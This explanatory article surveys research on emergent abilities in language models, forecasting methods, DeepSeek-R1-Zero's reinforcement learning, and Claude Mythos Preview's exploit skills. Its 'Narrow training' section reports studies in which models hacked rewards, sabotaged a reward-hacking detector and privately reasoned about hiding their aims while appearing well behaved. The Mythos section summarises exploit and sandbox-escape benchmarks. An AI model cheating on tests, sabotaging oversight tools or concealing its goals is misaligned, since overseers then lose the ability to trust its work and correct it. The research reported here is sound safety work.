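Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already falling in models whose scores were still at chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on three tasks with written answers, they tried several measures that give partial credit and still saw the jump on every measure.

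In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saving a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

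On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and a set of school mathematics problems in both languages. On these, all the models stayed at chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2 nats (3.2 bits) per token, and then began to improve. The researchers suspect that these four tests are harder, since the exams require wide knowledge, while the other eight tests include questions about a passage given to the model. They also see a possible parallel with grokking, the sudden generalisation that other researchers have observed in small networks trained on arithmetic.

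To check whether the scoring rule was responsible, they rescored the two exam tests using the probability that the model gave to the right option. This continuous measure also stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. Its result was less clear, because it improved before the threshold as well.

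Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task. For example, a model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets a better score of 0.75, although it knows just as little. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the LaMDA models' jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score. But Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks. Some of the smooth improvement may therefore have come from the models becoming less overconfident while they still knew nothing about the answers.

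The threshold is a problem for the view that scoring rules explain everything, but the change is milder than the word "jump" suggests, because scores climb gradually after the loss reaches 2.2. Before that point scores are flat, so someone who has only models with a loss above 2.2 can't tell from them that scores are about to rise. The figure of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because the loss depends on the training text, the division into tokens and the architecture, all of which Du and colleagues kept the same.

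In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that jumps can also come from the random seed, which both sides had overlooked. The seed is a number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train one model at each size, with one seed. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

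At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful group became the larger one. Suppose the chance of success is 30% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A laboratory that trains one model of each size could easily get two failures followed by a success, and report that the ability appeared suddenly. Another laboratory using different random seeds might see success at every size.

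The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. So the difference between models that had learned the method and models that had not was real. They also found a minimum size, since no one-layer model could handle the longer numbers, even when it scored perfectly on numbers of the length it was trained on. But the smallest models that succeeded were well below the size at which most models did, so a researcher who trained only one model per size would probably overestimate the threshold.

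A test of English grammar gave a similar split. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted either of two rules. One rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first, and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Models with three layers mixed the rules and scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different questions. With six layers and the same training text, the 80 models were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

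Nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times, so Zhao and colleagues approximated the experiment on two existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset some of the last weights at random and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies of the smaller model scored near zero and others scored 25% or more, while every copy of the larger model did about as well as guessing or better. The copies' losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so they could not be used to tell which copies had learned to handle the test. Nobody yet knows whether full training runs of much larger models vary in the same way. If they do, a forecast for such a skill has to be a probability, and a company that trains one large model will see only one of the possible outcomes.

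### Forecasting the loss, then the score

Developers forecast the average loss first because it is the most predictable measure. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to the planned model. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude in published studies. In an early success described in its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

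OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The company averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly even while success is rare. This required restricting the fit to problems that the small models solved at least occasionally, so the method could not forecast performance on problems that only a large model could solve.

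In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues tried to predict when models would begin to do better than chance at a task. They fine-tuned small models on tasks at which the models still scored no better than chance. According to Zhao and colleagues, the ability then appeared at a smaller scale, which suggests that small models may have the capacity for it but see too few examples in pretraining. Snell and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples, measured how the scale at which the ability appeared changed, and estimated what it would be without fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would do better than chance. The forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a much larger increase in computation, but this method works on the flat part of the curve, where other methods fail.

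Multiple-choice tests are among the most common tests, and their scores are hard to forecast. The score depends on whether the right option beats every wrong one, so a forecaster must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 5% to 20%, while the most likely wrong option goes from 10% to 25%. The larger model is four times as likely to write the right answer but still gets no credit. Wei and colleagues saw something similar on three BIG-Bench tasks, where the average loss on right and wrong options fell together in the smaller models. The two losses separated only at a certain scale, and scores rose at that point.

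A model's score can also jump when it learns the answer format. In the MMLU experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some copies scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they had not learned to reply with one of the four letters. Such a model may know a good deal of astronomy and still score nothing on the astronomy exam. Once it learns the format, its score rises at once to at least 25%, and its knowledge of astronomy begins to count.

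Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite a finding by Lourie and colleagues (2025) that only a minority of the curves fitted to test scores extrapolate reliably. They also show that average loss is a poor guide to test scores when models come from different developers. They compared the ranking of 18 models trained to reason by loss on ordinary web text with their ranking on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the match averaged 0.36. Du and colleagues had found a much closer relation between loss and scores, but among models that shared their training text and design.

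### Proxy metrics and their errors

One response is to predict which of two models will be better instead of predicting their exact scores. This is enough for a developer choosing between two collections of training text. DataDecide, which Magnusson and colleagues published in 2025, lets researchers check such predictions. It contains models trained on 25 collections at 14 small sizes, along with models of 1 billion parameters trained on the same collections. According to Patel and colleagues, DataDecide found that measures based on the probability of the right answer could predict the ranking of the larger models using 0.01% of the computation. The all-or-nothing score works badly at small sizes because nearly all the small models do no better than guessing.

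Patel and colleagues, writing in May 2026, went further and used the steps that lead to an answer. They give a model a solution that an expert has already written, which can be a person or a stronger model. The model doesn't have to solve anything. At each token they record what it would have predicted next and compare this with what the expert wrote. For instance, they check whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely ones. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, since agreement on a rare technical word may be more informative than agreement on "the":

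proxy metric = sum of (weight × measure) over the tokens ÷ sum of the weights

This gives 80 proxy metrics from a single pass over the solution. A model too weak to finish a proof may still assign high probability to most of its steps, so the metric can improve long before the test score does. On DataDecide, the best metric put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order while using about 0.001% of the larger model's computation. To match this accuracy with ordinary test scores, a developer would need small models that use more than 10% of the larger model's computation.

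Patel and colleagues also forecast actual scores, on ten multiple-choice tests that don't demand much reasoning. They used the saved versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, the open model described in the first section. They fitted their curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training:

| Test | Error using the proxy metric | Error using the loss | Error using computation |
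|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 0.3 points | 9.4 points | 10.5 points |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metric's average error of 2.4 percentage points is less than half that of either older method, but it was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. The loss was the most accurate on three and computation on two. Patel and colleagues say that the proxy metric was comparable on the other five, which is true of three of them but hardly of ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. Each figure also comes from one prediction about one final model, so a very small error may be partly luck.

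The factor of 18 measures how far the forecast reached within a single training run, for a model of fixed size. It doesn't show that anyone can forecast a model 18 times larger, or one with a different design, and Patel and colleagues leave both questions open. On the six hard reasoning tests, they extended the curve of the proxy metric to about four times the computation, with an average error of 3% of the metric's range. They did not forecast the scores on those tests, although a late and sudden rise would matter most on tests of this kind.

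### Known tests and unlisted abilities

Developers can now forecast average loss well over very large increases in computation if the method and data stay similar. They can forecast scores on established tests over shorter distances, typically with errors of a few percentage points, though some forecasts miss by much more. Forecasts are less accurate when small models score at chance, when success depends on the random seed, or when the design changes as models are scaled up. A trend that fits past models well may still fail to predict later ones. For example, Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the trend that evaluators had drawn for skill at cyberattacks.

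Abilities that no one has listed are much harder to forecast. Snell and colleagues needed examples of the task for fine-tuning, and Patel and colleagues needed expert solutions, so both methods require a task that someone has already thought of and written down. The closest thing to a forecast of new abilities in 2022 was an appendix in which Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks that no model could yet do better than by guessing, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. The list includes Python programming problems, which language models have since learned to solve. But Wei and colleagues didn't say how large a model would have to be to do these tasks, and their list could include only skills that BIG-Bench tested.

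## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reasoning learned from reward alone

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that became good at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning alone. After pretraining, DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to imitate and rewarded it only when its final answer was right. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and checked its work more often, although the reward did not depend on checking. Researchers still dispute where the skill came from, because the base model had already processed a large amount of mathematics during pretraining.

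### A reward for the final answer

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on good answers and went straight to reinforcement learning. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), justifies this by arguing that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them, so imitating them may keep a model from finding better methods.

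DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but didn't specify how to reason. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek scored mathematics and code automatically, and also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the reward, so a muddled argument that ended in the right number scored as well as a sound one.

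DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. For R1-Zero, it also avoided using a neural network to score answers, because a model may find answers during long training that the network scores too highly. This happened in another DeepSeek experiment, where the network's scores rose while the model's results on programming contests fell.

The main test was AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. The preprint reports that the share of right answers rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives a final score of 77.9%, which is the better figure to use. At that score, the model typically solved about 23 of the 30 problems, compared with fewer than five before the training. The run took 512 processors about 198 hours, and DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, on top of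 the cost of the base model.

Some of the score could come from memory, because the contest took place before the base model's training data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek had removed about six million mathematical texts that shared word sequences with test questions, but it acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. R1-Zero's 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is more convincing, because that contest was held after the cutoff.

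### Scoring each answer against its group

DeepSeek used a training rule called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to turn these rewards into changes in the weights. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the rule gives each one a score, called its advantage, relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

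If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The procedure then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Clipping limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

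An older rule, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO gets that estimate from the group of answers, which saves memory and computation. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls R1 "quite influential" in the field.

If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. A base model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before reward can make it better at that problem.

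The rule also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including tokens in false starts. A useful habit is reinforced only because it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose answers in which the model rechecks a step are right 30% of the time, and other answers are right 20% of the time. Rechecking then becomes more common over many thousands of answers, though no part of the reward refers to it. A student who works through old exams with only the final answers to check against gets similar feedback, but can usually find the step that went wrong and correct that step alone. R1-Zero wrote more than five million answers during training, far more than any student could.

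### Longer answers and more checking

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. DeepSeek found that words suggesting reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy improved most on hard problems. On a standard set of competition questions, it rose from about 55% to 90% at the highest of five difficulty levels, while at the easy levels it reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

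In one widely quoted answer, a partly trained version broke off an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to give a problem more thought. (Whether such written steps report the computation that actually produces an answer is a separate question.)

The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both length and accuracy jumped. The increase in "wait" looks like the sudden appearance of a new strategy, but the extra room may explain part of it, since a model near the length limit has no room to start again.

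Another part of the growth may come from the training rule. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is then penalised by 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. Because this penalty is smaller for longer answers, a model can drift towards writing more when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained a small model both ways. Without the divisions, answers still grew at first as rewards rose, but their growth then slowed, and wrong answers became considerably shorter with no loss of accuracy. Longer answers alone are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to reason more deeply.

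The self-checking also predated reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 competition questions, it already produced phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" and proposals to verify the problem. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without. Of the three senses of "emergent", "not targeted by training" fits the checking best, because the reward didn't depend on it, although the behaviour came from pretraining and reinforcement learning made it more common.

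DeepSeek trained the public version, DeepSeek-R1, differently because R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning, written in the first person, and then continued with further rounds of training. After the first stage, the model followed instructions better but scored only 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Later stages raised the score to 79.8%. R1's way of talking to itself therefore comes partly from its fine-tuning examples and is not purely the model's own discovery. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this vivid, human-sounding style mainly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers and could lead users to trust the model too much.

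### What the base model could already do

DeepSeek attributes much of R1-Zero's reasoning ability to pretraining. The base model had trained on large amounts of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. The company says this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

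Experiments on Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, show how easily one can underestimate a base model. Liu and colleagues tested the version with 1.5 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 7.9% with the instructions that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero and 33.1% with the question alone. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% with or without the instructions, if the training questions were varied enough. A researcher who used only DeepSeek's instructions would report a gain of more than 30 percentage points, although removing the instructions would have produced most of that gain without reinforcement learning.

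The choice of training questions mattered less when the prompt suited the model. With Qwen's own prompt, training on simple grade-school sums nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests. Such sums could hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the reward strengthened correct reasoning the model already had.

Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta with weaker pretraining in mathematics, gained very little from the same training. It gained much more after the researchers continued its pretraining on mathematical text. What a model can learn from reward seems to depend heavily on its pretraining.

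In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, whether or not its answers were right. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded right answers. Even rewarding wrong answers helped. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do.

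Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which on average favours tokens the model was already likely to produce. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short program while reasoning, even when it cannot run it, and answers with such code tend to be more accurate. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90%. Llama and Olmo models, which lack this useful habit, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

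The prompt may explain much of the gain as well. On the same model and test, Liu and colleagues had measured 50.6% with Qwen's prompt and 69.0% with the question alone. This 18-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. The random rewards may therefore have done little more than undo the harm from an unsuitable prompt. The random-reward experiment is a good reason to distrust results obtained only with Qwen models, but it doesn't show that accurate rewards are unnecessary, since the other model families needed them.

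### What happens with a hundred attempts

If reward only makes existing solutions more frequent, a base model should be able to find the same solutions given enough tries. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), using a measure called pass@k. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

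pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.02, a model has a 2% chance of solving the problem in one attempt. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods mostly make a model better at picking solutions it could already produce, and make some other solutions less likely.

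An invented example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose that a base model has a 2% chance on each of ten problems. Training raises the chance to 90% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by the base model | Problems solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks each question only once, although it can solve fewer problems in total. Many later studies support this reading, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), and several report that a model's answers become less varied during training.

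Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability by counting lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in a thousand attempts. But Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on programming tasks, where random guessing almost never works, and they checked some of the mathematical solutions by hand. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

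The measure also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. An engineer with a full set of tests can run a hundred programs and keep the one that passes, but a student with a hundred answers to a geometry problem, two of them right, is not much better off than before. Taking the most common answer raised R1-Zero's AIME score in the preprint from 71.0% to 86.7%, but this doesn't work when right answers are rare. For most users, going from 2% to 90% correct answers is a new ability in practice, even if the base model could have produced the same text.

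### Evidence that training can add something

Nvidia researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The starting model failed some of the puzzles no matter how many attempts it was given, while the trained model often solved them. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, extra training did little to raise pass@k with many attempts, or lowered it, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

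*ProRL* is the best direct counterexample to the view that reward never adds anything, but it has weaknesses. The starting model was a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on answers from R1, rather than an ordinary base model. A few hundred failures also can't rule out a small chance of success, since a model that solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts will fail all of 256 attempts about 97% of the time.

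*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits evidence from both sides. It argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps a model can already do, which makes possible long chains of reasoning that were absent before. The arithmetic is the same as for the multi-digit answers in the previous section. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the chain about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the chain 36% of the time.

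*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts the working chain as a new ability. A critic could reply that training only made familiar steps more reliable. Both descriptions fit the example, and which one to use depends on whether "ability" means the steps or solving the whole problem. The example also suggests why the studies disagree. On short problems the base model will match the trained model within a few hundred attempts, but on long ones it may never match it in any test researchers can afford to run.

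The order of the training problems may matter too, since the model learns nothing from a group of answers with no successes. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems, so that the model has some chance of success by the time it reaches the hard ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond what its base model could do.

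The most recent work, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), tries to find where in a solution the trained model diverges from its base model. It intervenes on one base model as it works on hard competition problems, and compares several of the proposed explanations. It attributes the trained model's gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make. If this holds for other models, the base model would already produce most of a good solution on its own, and training would matter at the few points where it would otherwise make a mistake. One pair of models is too few to tell whether it does hold.

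Small models can also acquire reasoning by imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on answers from R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME. When the company instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the model scored only 47%. So the smaller model was able to learn more than it had learned from reward alone. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the reasoning patterns a larger base model develops are important. On that reading, the base model again matters as much as the reward.

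The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens and combines abilities the model gained in pretraining, well enough that the trained model can solve problems the base model almost never would. The claim that R1-Zero learned to reason from reward alone is true only of the last stage of its training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow training can have broad effects, as with the chats that made Claude behave better when using software tools. The effects can also be harmful, as Berti and colleagues note in their survey. The clearest early case involved ordinary fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile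 answers about 20% of the time, such as praise for the idea that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

The flawed code alone did not cause this. A model trained on the same code showed no broad change when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. An assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code, unlike one helping a teacher, resembles the malicious characters in the pretraining text.

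In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this idea by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such fine-tuning. One pattern of activity grew stronger. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. As with self-checking in R1-Zero, training seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned from text.

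In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers trained a pretrained model further on documents about how to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, its scores for several other kinds of misconduct rose sharply, although the training had not rewarded these.

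When the researchers asked the model to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Its tools were on average 65% as effective as those from a normal model. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about appearing well behaved while hiding other aims. Standard safety training with human preferences removed most of the problem in ordinary chats, but misconduct remained in tasks where the model acted more independently, so a company that tested only chats could have missed it.

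The researchers had deliberately taught this model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so the percentages are not estimates of how often released models behave this way. The experiment does show that cheating on programs can lead to misconduct elsewhere. In a further test, Anthropic changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic proposes that pretraining links cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more likely to behave badly in other ways, and that permission to cheat weakens this link. The company calls the method inoculation prompting and has begun to use it in training Claude.

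## Claude Mythos Preview and skill at exploiting software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find security flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Largely because of this skill, the company decided against a general release and gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, on Anthropic's website: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

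### What "not explicitly trained" could mean

To repair a flaw, a programmer has to read the code, work out how it can fail, reproduce the failure and test the repair. An attacker needs many of the same skills, so training that rewards working repairs could also make a model better at attacks. Carlini and colleagues make this point about Mythos Preview, which improved at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

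Outsiders can't check the claim, because they don't know what the model trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's main report on the model, describes the training data as a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Its account of the training process doesn't list the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) described the security skills of previous Claude models as byproducts of making generally useful assistants. It reports that Anthropic had since assigned researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws, and that they deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. An undated Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, seeks someone to design reinforcement-learning tasks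 for defensive security and deliver them into "production training runs".

Neither document shows what Mythos Preview was trained on. The claim could be true even if the model was trained for months to find and repair flaws, as long as nobody trained it to exploit them. It could also mean that the training included no security tasks at all, which would be much more surprising. In either case, the pretraining data almost certainly included writing about software flaws, because the public internet contains a great deal of it.

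Test scores can't show whether a company trained a skill deliberately, because it may target the skill in one model and get it as a byproduct in another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025) noted that general improvements in the company's models carried over into other capabilities. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described that model as the first the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities.

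Anthropic's measurements of general ability give its explanation some support. If security skill follows from general ability, an unusually large gain in security skill should come with one in general ability. Anthropic combines hundreds of tests into one index of general ability, and found that the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where it divided the two periods. The estimate is rough because few of the tests were hard enough for the new model. Anthropic credits the general gains it can identify to advances by human researchers, but keeps the details confidential.

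### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Attacking software takes two skills. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in a program. Exploit development means using a known weakness to do something the program's owner never authorised, such as running the attacker's own code (arbitrary code execution). Many flaws only crash a program, and an expert can take a long time to find a way to do more with them.

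Language models were already good at finding software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had given the model standard analysis tools but no special instructions.

Opus 4.6 was much worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. It produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

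Those successes involved only a few flaws. Anthropic describes a formal version of the Firefox test that consisted of 250 attempts and left out some of the browser's defences. In almost every successful attempt, Mythos Preview picked the same two flaws. It still did better than earlier models after the researchers removed those two. Altogether it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one unreliably.

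### Three tests of exploitation

Two new benchmarks in 2026 measured exploitation in more detail. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws that developers have already fixed in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and must develop an exploit. Automatic checks test for 16 separate capabilities, arranged in five tiers that end with full code execution.

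Every model could trigger the flaws. Among the Claude models, only Opus 4.6 and its successors got any further, and most attempts then stopped at V8's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a flaw from affecting the rest of the browser. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox in more than half of the cases and achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model achieved full code execution with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. One other model did so on two flaws with its own harness.

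ExploitGym, a benchmark led by university researchers, covers 898 already fixed flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and many open-source projects. Each attempt lasts up to two hours, and the main version of the test switches off the usual security defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including successes through a flaw other than the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36. A perfect score is impossible because the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow code execution at all.

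Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks itself, although the creators of ExploitBench checked its results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did its own testing. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

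| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full code execution | 21 of 41 flaws | 0 |
| ExploitGym, using the intended flaw | 157 of 898 tasks | 15 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 22 of 32 | 16 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 3 of 10 attempts | 0 |

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but can't say how it would do against well-defended ones. Anthropic reports another outside test in which an early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

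Memory might explain some of the benchmark results, since information about the older flaws was public. To reduce this possibility, Cheng and colleagues tested the models on 12 attacks that became public after their training data ended. The attacks targeted smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview was the only model that could reproduce all 12 in simulation. It also found previously unknown flaws, which is hard to attribute to memory. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

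### Epoch AI's index of cyber skill

Each of these tests covers a different part of the skill, and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploitation, into a single score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, adapted its index of general ability for this purpose. The general index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and tests on the same scale. In a common form of the method:

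expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Because these estimates account for each test's difficulty, two models' ratings can be compared even if the models took different tests.

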